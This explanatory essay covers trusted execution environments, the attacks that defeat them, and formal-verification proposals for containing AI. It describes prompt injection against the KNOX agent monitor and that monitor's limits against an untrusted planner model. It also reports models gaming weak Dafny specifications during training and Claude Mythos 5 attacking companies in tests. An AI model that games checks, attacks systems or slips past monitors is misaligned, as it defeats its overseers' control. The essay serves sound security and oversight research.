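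On an ordinary server, the host's software can read and change everything in a virtual machine's memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD prevents this. Intel's TDX differs mainly in names and details. AMD's chip contains a small separate processor, called the secure processor, that creates a random key for each virtual machine. The chip encrypts data before sending it to memory and decrypts it when it returns, so the memory and the wires leading to it carry only encrypted data. The host could still swap one piece of encrypted memory for another, so the chip also keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page and checks it when software accesses memory. The host can still refuse to run the virtual machine, and no design can prevent this because the host controls the power.

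Customers also need to know that the virtual machine contains the right software. When the machine starts, the secure processor computes a measurement, a fingerprint of the machine's initial contents that would be completely different if a single byte changed. On request, the processor signs a report containing the measurement and its own firmware version, using a key derived from a secret built into the chip at the factory. Anyone can check the signature against AMD's certificates.

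### Releasing a model's weights

Suppose a developer wants to run a model in a rented data centre without letting the data centre copy it. The exchange could go like this:

1. The developer prepares a virtual machine containing the software that runs the model, but no secrets, and records its measurement. The developer uploads it along with the weights, encrypted with a key *K* that stays on the developer's own key server.
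2. The data centre starts the virtual machine, and the processor measures it.
3. Inside its protected memory, the virtual machine generates a public key and a matching private key. It requests a report that includes the public key and a random number from the key server.
4. The key server checks that the signature leads back to AMD, that the firmware is up to date, and that the measurement is the approved one. The random number rules out an old report. The key server also checks a report from the Nvidia processor.
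5. If everything matches, the key server encrypts *K* with the virtual machine's public key. Only that virtual machine can recover *K* and decrypt the weights.

If the data centre altered the software to save a copy of the weights, the measurement would change and the key server would not release *K*. But the signed report is the key server's only evidence about the machine. Someone who obtains a chip's signing key can put the approved measurement in a false report, receive *K*, and decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer.

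A genuine report can also mislead, because it identifies the software but not the machine's location or owner. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a client checked a legitimate server but encrypted its data for a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The problem affected the system that WhatsApp uses to process messages with AI in the cloud.

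### The attacks of autumn 2025

Researchers published three attacks that autumn, all using an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and its memory. They worked because memory encryption in server TEEs is predictable. If *k* is the virtual machine's key, *a* an address and *m* the data written there, the encrypted value is

*c* = E*ₖ*(*a*, *m*)

Writing the same data to the same memory address always produces the same encrypted value. If a memory cell holds either "yes" or "no", someone watching the wires sees one encrypted value for every "yes" and another for every "no". They cannot decrypt either, but if they learn which is which, they can read every later value in that cell. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes this as building a dictionary from encrypted values to plain ones. The attack works only where memory holds one of a few possible values, but some steps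 in computing a signature meet that condition, so an attacker can piece together a signing key.

The chip could avoid this by adding a counter *n* that increases with every write:

*c* = E*ₖ*(*a*, *n*, *m*)

If the chip added a changing counter to the encryption, repeated data would look different each time. The chip could also detect replay, in which an attacker puts back an old encrypted value, because the old value would have an old counter. Without a counter, an attacker could put back last week's encrypted bank balance and it would decrypt correctly. But the chip has to store and protect counters for all of its memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that SGX on personal computers had stronger encryption, and that Intel gave it up to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Intel has indicated that no update can change this on existing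 chips.

| Attack | Equipment | Memory type | Products affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | under $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX | a key for signing attestation reports |
| Battering RAM | about $50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel attestation keys, and a signing key from inside an AMD virtual machine |

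WireTap only records memory traffic (Underhill, 2025, *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*). *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that extracting a key takes about 45 minutes. Battering RAM, by contrast, redirects the processor to memory it should not be using. Researchers at KU Leuven built Battering RAM with colleagues in Birmingham, and the university notes that it leaves no trace.

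TEE.fail was the most serious of the three because it worked on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at around $170,000, so it seemed feasible only for well-funded laboratories. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that had every update installed and passed Intel's own checks as fully trusted. They could use such a key to sign a false attestation report on any computer. They could also present an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own, without breaking Nvidia's chip, and then run AI software with no protection.

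The attacker also has to control the host's operating system. For a data centre's owner, that is no obstacle.

### Is it fair to exclude physical access?

Intel says that TEE.fail does not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD plans no fix for the same reason (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Asad and colleagues defend the exclusion but acknowledge that, oddly, it requires the customer to trust the cloud company not to tamper with the hardware while distrusting the same company's software. Whether that makes sense depends on who the customer is worried about.

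Excluding physical attacks from the threat model is mostly reasonable for a hospital or a bank renting from a large cloud company. Its likeliest attackers are a hacker who has taken over the host, a dishonest administrator working remotely, and another customer on the same machine, none of whom can open the server. The exclusion is less reasonable for a European customer who chose a TEE because a foreign government might force the provider to hand over data, since a government that can compel a provider to copy a disk can also compel it to install an interposer.

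A model developer has more to lose. Stolen weights cannot be recalled, and a thief needs to succeed at only one of the sites where the model runs. A $1,000 device will not deter a thief who wants a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. TEEs still help the developer against remote intruders, and against staff who have passwords but no access to the machines. When the model runs in somebody else's building, the developer also needs locks, guards and inspections, plus a key server that releases *K* only to listed chips known to be in secure places. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects were adopting such lists and location checks. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 20 industry and government experts, confidential computing ranked fourth in importance for AI security and a tamper-proof module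 for weights ranked eighth. These rankings reflect demand for this protection and are not evidence that present products provide it.

The exclusion fails completely for a government that wants to check what a rival is running on its AI chips. The rival owns the building, employs skilled engineers, and has years to work and a strong reason to cheat. A list of approved chips would not help, because the rival holds those chips. Chuang and colleagues examined a milder version of this problem in BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum blockchain that uses TDX so that nobody has to trust the people operating the machines. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade on them undetected. A government could rely on attestation only if it could also independently confirm that nobody had opened the servers.

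A newer attack makes the exclusion harder for anyone to defend. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer, built from $159 of parts, that works on DDR5 at full speed. It drops selected writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. On TDX, the researchers used this to give their own virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one, and the processor signed the false report. Installing the device takes only one short visit, and the rest of the attack happens in software. A contractor could install it, or someone could plant it while the server is being shipped.

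The manufacturers have fixed some weaknesses. AMD's chips now check at start-up for two addresses that lead to the same memory, which the earlier BadRAM attack relied on, and include the result in the attestation report. Recent AMD chips can also prevent the host's software from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory, which stops dictionary attacks from software. However, TEE.fail still worked on these chips because the wires carry the same encrypted values as before. TDX has a stronger integrity mode that blocks some uses of DDRop, but it does not prevent the forged measurement.

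### Attacks that need only software

A remote attacker, human or AI, cannot install an interposer. If the protected virtual machine offers a service on the network, the attacker can look for a flaw in that service, and the TEE does not prevent this because the flawed program runs inside it. The attacker can also go through the host, perhaps by escaping from a neighbouring virtual machine. The TEE helps against this second attack, because an attacker who controls the host's software still needs a flaw in the TEE or a side channel.

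Google's engineers reviewed TDX with Intel's cooperation and found five flaws, which are described in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026). One let the host take over a protected virtual machine completely, and the other four leaked memory from the trusted software at the centre of TDX. That software had grown by almost 35,000 lines since its first version, largely to support moving running virtual machines between computers. Intel has fixed all five flaws, and Google found no sign that anyone had used them against its customers. The reviewers used Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*. Today's models are far stronger, so AI attackers can presumably search this code too.

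AMD's weakness lay in the connections inside its chips. During start-up, the secure processor writes the table of which virtual machine owns which memory, but the untrusted host controls how those writes are routed. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, showed that a malicious host could misdirect them, and the secure processor would continue as if the memory were protected. The host could then read and change protected memory and forge reports. According to Tom's Hardware, the attack succeeded every time. In September, *Mior* (2026) achieved the same result by a different misdirection. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, from the same research project, argues that these connections, which are part of the trusted computing base, involve too many interacting components to test exhaustively or verify formally at scale.

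Another 2026 attack undermined AMD's method for recovering from flaws. Each chip contains a secret seed, and each firmware version gets its own signing key derived from it. In simplified form, the chip starts with *s*₂₅₅, the seed, and computes

*s*ᵢ₋₁ = H(*s*ᵢ)

where H is a hash function that nobody can run backwards. Firmware version 5 receives *s*₅. It can compute *s*₄ but not *s*₆, so an attacker who takes over old firmware cannot sign as a newer version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, took over old firmware on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP chips and from there extracted the seed itself, which gives the keys for every version. No firmware update can restore trust in a chip after that, because all its future keys come from the same seed.

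Both this attack and the misdirection attacks involve changing a server's firmware or the way it starts up. An operator can do that easily, but a remote intruder may find it hard to do or hard to hide. Other attacks require less control over the server. CISPA, a German research centre, reports that its StackWarp attack uses a flaw in AMD processors to get past SEV-SNP. *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software on the host can recover a protected virtual machine's data from traces left in an AMD processor's cache.

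Side channels can also reveal what people ask an AI model. Before a model processes a prompt, a program called a tokeniser converts the text into numbers by looking up each piece in a large table. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) found in *TDXRay* that a malicious host can observe which parts of the table the program uses and reconstruct the prompt, without decrypting any memory. Nvidia's protection doesn't prevent this, because the lookup happens on the main processor before the graphics processor is involved. The researchers warned Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2025. They also built a tokeniser that uses memory in the same way whatever the text, with an acceptable loss of speed. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) also makes software inside the TEE responsible for preventing such leaks. Software can do this, but every customer then has to find and fix the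 leaks.

Against a remote attacker, a TEE is a useful extra layer of defence that manufacturers can often repair when it fails. A hostile operator can use the interposers as well as all of these software attacks. On present hardware, a determined operator needs some skill and effort to defeat a TEE, but very little money.

### What the measurement leaves out

Even an accurate attestation report from an uncompromised chip proves little about how the software will behave. Asad and colleagues write that a measurement is "identity, not behavior". If the approved software contains a memory flaw or a backdoor, every machine running it will still attest correctly. The measurement also covers only what the virtual machine contained when it started, so it would not reveal an attacker who took over the machine later.

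Attestation combines well with formal verification because a measurement can show that a machine loaded the exact file a proof covers. However, the rest of the virtual machine usually includes a Linux kernel and other unverified code.

The gap is wider for AI models. A fingerprint of the weights can show that a server is running the model a laboratory tested, but not whether that model is honest or safe. If Anthropic had run its July test exercises in TEEs, the attestation reports would have confirmed that the right software and model were running while Claude Mythos 5 was attacking real companies.

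### A regulator's sandbox inside a TEE

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) is a proposal to make attestation cover what a model does. It starts from the European Union's AI Act, which requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes where companies can test AI systems under supervision. Companies want to keep their weights secret, and regulators want evidence they can check themselves. KNOX is unrelated to Knox, the system for verifying HSMs.

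KNOX runs an AI agent inside Intel TDX and an Nvidia H100. One model, the planner, reads the user's request and lists the exact actions the agent should take, such as reading a file and then sending a particular email. KNOX turns this plan into a manifest that also states which system calls the agent may make, which privacy laws apply and when the agent must stop. A second model, the executor, carries out the plan. The executor may read web pages or messages containing hidden malicious instructions, so a monitor checks each action the executor proposes against the manifest and blocks any that don't match.

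The monitor records every action and decision in a log that nobody can quietly edit. If *m*ᵢ is the fingerprint of entry *i*, the log computes

*c*ᵢ = H(*c*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *i* ‖ *m*ᵢ)

Each value in the chain depends on the one before, so deleting or changing any entry changes the last value, which the hardware signs. Several regulators can recompute the chain independently without seeing the weights.

In tests with 40 simulated services, KNOX's monitor blocked every action outside the plan and allowed every action in it. This result was almost guaranteed, because the monitor only checks whether two fingerprints match. A more informative test used 100 cases of forbidden system calls, including some made inside a tool, where the monitor cannot detect them. The monitor alone stopped 74 per cent, and adding Linux's own restrictions stopped the rest. Decisions about privacy law need judgement, so KNOX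 gives them to another AI model, which made mistakes.

| Executor | Unlawful disclosures blocked | Lawful disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

The checks and signatures added less than 1 per cent to the running time. That figure excludes the overhead of the TEE itself, which earlier studies put below 7 per cent.

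KNOX protects against outsiders who plant instructions in what the agent reads. It gives much less protection against an untrustworthy model, because the planner decides what is allowed. If the planner put a harmful action in the plan, the monitor would let it through unless another rule forbade it. Duddu and colleagues tested small, publicly available models and assumed that these came from trusted sources. A regulator would most want to examine powerful models that nobody yet has reason to trust. The rigid plan would also block an agent that sensibly changed course, although Duddu and colleagues argue that a regulator can treat the share of blocked actions as evidence in itself.

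Duddu and colleagues suggest that KNOX could have let regulators confirm that an agent had no network access in cases such as the incident at Hugging Face. But they acknowledge that the hardware's report does not directly show whether the restrictions on system calls were ever switched on, and they leave that to future work. Side channels remain a risk, and physical attacks are out of scope. Excluding physical attacks matters a great deal if the company under inspection also owns the server, and they accept that KNOX's guarantees cannot be relied on until manufacturers defend against attacks on DDR5 memory.

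## Proposals for containing software that AI writes or attacks

KNOX checks an AI agent's actions one by one while the agent works. Other proposals would do more of the checking before the software runs, by requiring a proof about the program, its container or the computers it runs on. The most ambitious proposals would prove limits on what an AI system can do to the physical world.

### Running only programs that come with a proof

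George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) addresses a problem in operating systems, not AI. An operating system may run a stranger's program inside its kernel for speed. A typical example is a packet filter, which examines each message arriving from the network and decides whether an application should receive it. A malicious filter could take over the machine, so Necula proposed that the stranger supply a proof that the program is safe. The kernel then only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one.

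The same procedure suits programs that an AI model writes:

1. The host publishes a safety policy. For a packet filter, this might be that the program reads only the message it receives and always finishes.
2. The model submits the compiled program together with a proof.
3. The host reads the program and works out what would have to be true for it to obey the policy. It does not rely on the model's own statement of this.
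4. A small checker tests whether the proof establishes that statement.
5. If the proof passes, the host runs exactly the program it examined. Otherwise it refuses, and the model can try again.

Suppose a message occupies *n* bytes from address *p* onwards. The filter reads a number *x* from the message and then reads the byte at *p* + *x*. The host requires a proof that this address is inside the message, whatever the message contains. No such proof exists, because an attacker can send a message in which *x* is too large. If the model adds a check so that the filter continues only when *x* < *n*, the statement becomes

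if 0 ≤ *x* < *n*, then *p* ≤ *p* + *x* ≤ *p* + *n* − 1

which is true and easy to prove. The host doesn't have to trust whoever delivers the program either. Altering the program alters the statement, so the old proof either fails or shows that the new version is safe too.

Necula and Peter Lee tried this with real packet filters. The filters ran faster than ones that relied on an interpreter or on extra checks at each memory access, because the proof made those checks unnecessary. Linux's eBPF also checks programs before running them in the kernel, but the programs come without proofs. It has to analyse each program to establish that it is safe, which makes it much more complicated than a proof checker. Anthropic found logic bugs in eBPF, among other places, this year.

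Proof-carrying code was long impractical for anything much more complicated than memory rules, because people had to write the proofs. AI models can now do a lot of that work, and *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) argues for making such proofs a normal part of AI-written software. Emergence AI's *VCG* describes a coding agent that turns a plain-English request into a Python program and proves what it can in Dafny, a language with a built-in automatic prover. The agent rejects proofs that establish nothing and labels the components it could not verify. A host that required proofs would have to refuse those components or run them in a sandbox.

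*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) starts from cryptographic code already in use. A tool translates the Rust code into Lean, and a library of cryptographic definitions provides the specifications. AI provers then write the proofs, which Lean checks. The host has to trust the translation as well as Lean.

An AI model may also learn to satisfy the specification without writing the intended program. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT thesis, Tan (2026) trained models by rewarding them when Dafny accepted their programs. The score rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent, but Tan found that the models were exploiting weak specifications. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models retry using Dafny's error messages, training raised the success rate from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent.

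This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to prove that a program does its job, because every job needs its own specification. It matters less for Necula's kind of safety policy. A packet filter that does nothing obeys the policy and is harmless, though useless. One policy can cover thousands of programs, so it can be worth having specialists spend months examining it. However, the proof establishes less, since a filter that obeys the policy may still discard the wrong messages.

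The host will turn away even safe programs if the model cannot find a proof for them. Tan also tested models on a large cryptography project, and the early results were weak. A company that needs a program today will be tempted to run it without the proof.

### A verified interpreter as the container

A host can prove the container correct once instead of asking for a proof of each program. An interpreter, which is a program that reads another program and carries out its instructions, can serve as the container. The program inside can do only what the interpreter offers, so if the interpreter has no function for opening files, the program cannot open one unless it exploits a flaw in the interpreter.

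CPython, the interpreter that runs almost all Python code, has many such flaws. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 copy its C functions into Lean line by line. The agents tested each copy against the real interpreter on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it, and a second agent reviewed the work. By November they had finished 4,071 functions, about 16 per cent of CPython, and filed 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. The rest of CPython probably contains many more, so CPython alone is a poor container for hostile code.

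In the Anthropic and Theorem project that produced the no-crash proofs, Claude wrote a new interpreter in Rust for a subset of Python instead of repairing CPython. It then used Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, to prove that the interpreter follows CPython's semantics, the rules for what each Python instruction does. OpenNET does not list the features in the subset.

The theorem guarantees only that programs run according to the rules, so choosing the subset in effect sets the security policy. If the subset has no way to reach the network, the theorem rules out a program reaching it. If the subset includes opening files, the theorem guarantees only that the interpreter opens them correctly.

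Python also has no precise written definition. The manual covers normal use, but Andrews and Zhang point out that it has little on odd cases, such as an object that changes a dictionary while Python is searching that dictionary. Somebody had to work out the rules from CPython's behaviour and could have got them wrong. Anthropic and Theorem therefore ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters, and the results matched in 99.95 per cent of cases. OpenNET attributes the roughly 850 mismatches to known edge cases. These differences matter to someone replacing CPython, but most are probably harmless for containment, because a wrong result does not in itself let a program escape.

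The bigger drawback is that a small subset of Python is not enough for an agent that writes software, though it could be enough for smaller jobs. *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* (Willison, 2026) gives the example of plugins, which are small additions to a larger program. Plugins for Willison's data tools currently run with all the privileges of the program they extend, and Willison wants to run such code without access to unapproved files or the network.

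Willison's solution is to run MicroPython, a compact version of Python, inside WebAssembly. A memory flaw in MicroPython would then damage only MicroPython's own region of memory. The verified interpreter's theorem should instead rule out such flaws. A cautious host could run the verified interpreter inside WebAssembly, so that an attacker would have to get past both.

### Verifying the computers that AI runs on

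Servers and networks also need protection from attackers who want a model's weights and from AI agents that try to leave their sandboxes. RAND, an American research institute, consulted 23 experts for a June 2026 study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs, according to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026).

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presents a design for data centres that run AI models under unusually strict protection. Each component has only the features it needs, and engineers use formal methods for the most important components, including the protocols that connect zones. The data centre has limited connections to the outside, fixed software and few people with physical access. These restrictions make proofs much more practical, because software that never changes only needs to be verified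 once. They also rule out most commercial uses, so RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND says builders could start now with existing technology.

RAND is also paying for a test on ordinary software. Galois' *High Voltage* describes the company's attempt with Math, Inc. to verify the handshake of WireGuard, which sets up encrypted connections between computers. The handshake code is about 1,200 lines long and already part of the Linux kernel. The companies want to use AI to prove, faster than people could without it, that the code follows its protocol and is memory-safe. Success would cover only a tiny part of the software in a data centre.

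Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, argues that a specification can rule out attacks its writers have not thought of. He is answering sceptics who object that attackers keep inventing new methods, and that nobody can write a specification against an unknown one. Suppose a service adds positive numbers, and its owners have proved that it only outputs positive numbers. If some message let an attacker run any code on the service, the attacker could make it output zero. That would contradict the theorem, so no such message exists, even though the specification doesn't mention buffer overflows or any other way of breaking in.

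The argument is valid as long as the proof's assumptions hold, but it covers only takeover, not misuse of what a system permits. A server that admits anyone with the right password is working as specified when it admits a thief who has the password. Claude Mythos 5 also did not need a flaw in GitHub to create false identities there. Chlipala also accepts that people can overlook things that belong in a specification, such as secrets leaking through timing.

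This may be why the experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked formal verification only ninth in importance. They wanted it for preventing specific dangerous actions, such as copying data out without permission. Systems for deciding what AI agents may do ranked third, which makes sense because someone has to decide on a rule before anyone can prove that a system enforces it. One of the agenda's authors co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that could profit from the recommendation on formal verification. RAND told the independent reviewers about the conflict and asked them to look for bias.

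### Proving limits on effects in the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024), proposes a way to guarantee what an AI system does to the world outside the computer. The approach has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can also be a probability, such as a limit on the chance of an accident.

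Suppose an AI system controls the heater of a water tank that must never get hotter than 90 degrees. The world model has two rules. The water warms by at most 2 degrees a minute while the heater is on, and does not warm at all while it is off. A simple gate between the AI system and the heater reads the thermometer once a minute and allows heating only if the temperature is 88 degrees or less. If *T* is the temperature at one reading and *T*′ the temperature at the next, then

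if *T* ≤ 88, then *T*′ ≤ 88 + 2 = 90

if 88 < *T* ≤ 90, then *T*′ ≤ *T* ≤ 90

A tank that starts at 90 degrees or below therefore stays there, whatever the AI system requests. The proof covers the gate and the tank, so nobody has to understand the billions of numbers inside the AI model. ARIA, a British government research agency, committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop similar gatekeepers for much harder problems, such as running an electricity grid.

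Now suppose limescale makes the thermometer read 5 degrees too low. The gate allows heating until the water is actually 93 degrees, so it can reach 95. The proof contains no mistake, but the world model left out limescale.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that this problem prevents formal verification from protecting against the dangers people worry about most. A proof is about symbols, and whether it applies to the world depends on measurements and models that nobody can prove correct. To prove that a new molecule will not harm people, for example, one would need a reliable model of the human body. Dickson also points out that a proof about a machine does not show that the machine in front of an inspector matches the description used in the proof. Remote attestation addresses part of this problem, but only if nobody has tampered with the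 hardware.

Defenders of the approach can reply that a model doesn't have to be exact if it allows for uncertainty, as the heater model does by giving only a maximum rate of warming. If the thermometer might be wrong by 5 degrees, the engineers can lower the gate's limit from 88 to 83, and the guarantee holds again. The gate can also block any action that the model doesn't cover. These measures work well for a tank and plausibly for parts of a grid, where engineers already use models with safety margins. They work badly where the uncertainty is so large that the gate would have to block almost everything.

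Harm to people is harder to specify than temperature. An AI system that sends emails might persuade an employee to reveal a password. A rule against sending email would prevent this but make the system useless. A rule against deceiving people would need a mathematical definition of deception and a model of how the reader will react, and nobody has either. Dickson's criticism therefore seems right for an assistant that talks to the public, but much too pessimistic for a controller with a few measurable effects.

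### Why people do not use verified code

Even if proofs took little effort to produce, other obstacles to verification would remain. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes a verified version of TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, which took about ten years to develop and has few users. Its functions differ from those of OpenSSL, the popular unverified library, so developers would have to rewrite their applications to switch. Firefox's developers hesitated over the verified library HACL* because the generated code did not match their house style.

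Old software often has no specification, and the people who knew what it was supposed to do may have retired. COBOL, a language from 1959 that banks and governments still rely on, is especially difficult because each vendor added its own extensions, which left many versions to define. Researchers who tried to define the language mathematically in the 1990s said they had covered only 40 per cent of it. AI can help people reconstruct what an old program does, but someone still has to decide which of its behaviours are mistakes.

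Maintainers would also have to update the proofs whenever they add a feature, and many are volunteers who have never used a proof assistant. AI models could take over much of this work. Tolmach and Klaus note that a formal model is useful even without a finished proof, because developers can test later versions of the program against it. Organisations such as water utilities will probably still be slow to adopt verified software, since they are cautious even about installing urgent patches.

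Everyone who uses an open-source library benefits from a proof about it, but its maintainers bear most of the cost, so each user has reason to wait for somebody else to pay. So far the money has come from companies and institutions with broader interests, such as RAND for WireGuard and the Ethereum Foundation for the cryptography that Klaus and colleagues verified.

Funders also have to choose what to secure first. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends widely used programs of under 200,000 lines. It estimates the effort from seL4, assuming 20 person-years for 10,000 lines and effort that grows with the square of the size. A program of *n* lines would then take

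20 × (*n* ÷ 10,000)² person-years

without help from AI. The table applies this formula to four of the essay's candidates.

| Program | Lines of code | Person-years by the formula | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | 50,000 | 500 | AWS has proved properties of parts of two components |
| zlib | 55,000 | about 600 | Claude has proved that Linux's version follows the published standard |
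| KVM | 150,000 | 4,500 | university researchers have built a separate verified version |
| SQLite | 156,000 | about 4,900 | the liblzma team considered it and chose an easier target |

The essay predates the proofs of October 2026, and its figures now look far too high for some tasks. Claude's zlib proof was one part of a project that took weeks, which is hard to reconcile with 600 person-years, although the comparison is rough because Linux contains only a cut-down copy of zlib.

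zlib is a good first choice for other reasons too. It runs almost everywhere, reads files from strangers, changes rarely and has a published standard that can serve as its specification. The WireGuard handshake has similar advantages. A browser is just as exposed to attack, but it changes every week and no document defines everything it should do.

### Rewriting old code or proving it as it stands

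AI has made it much cheaper for owners of old C code either to rewrite it in a memory-safe language such as Rust or to leave it unchanged and prove properties of the compiled program.

Rewriting software in Rust has a lasting benefit because the compiler also checks every future change. The difficulty is making sure that the new program behaves like the old one. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes moving the service through which customers' programs reach Claude from Python to Rust. Python is already memory-safe, and the company made the change to save processor time. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week. Checking it was harder, because users of a live system often depend on quirks that no test covers. Anthropic used the old service as the standard of correctness, and teams of Claude agents found and fixed the differences. The maintainers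 of a C library would find this harder because they cannot see how most of their users' programs behave.

Rust programs still depend on unsafe code, including many passages in the standard library that nearly all of them use. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* describes a campaign that offers cash rewards for proofs about the library. An automatic tool generated 16,748 test harnesses for Kani, the checker that AWS uses on Firecracker, and Kani verified 11,970 of them, or 71 per cent. A harness that did not pass does not necessarily indicate a bug. The campaign shows that moving to Rust reduces the code that needs a proof but does not eliminate it.

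A proof about the compiled program doesn't risk changing the program's behaviour, except where it exposes a bug that needs fixing. OpenNET describes this as the main advantage of Anthropic and Theorem's method. The method also leaves the C source unchanged, so the next programmer to edit it can introduce a new memory flaw that goes unnoticed until somebody reruns the proof. Rust's compiler would usually reject such a flaw while the programmer was still working on the code.

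Verifying the existing program therefore makes most sense for stable libraries with many users, while rewriting it makes most sense for code that changes often. New code can have both protections. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company develops new cryptography in Rust and proves in Lean that it matches the published standards, with AI agents helping to write the proofs.

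Neither approach does much to protect an old COBOL payment system. Memory flaws are rarely its main danger, and a proof that it never crashes would not show that it pays the right people. A rewrite would have to reproduce decades of undocumented rules. Until somebody writes those rules down, the system's owners will get more protection by restricting which people and computers can connect to it.
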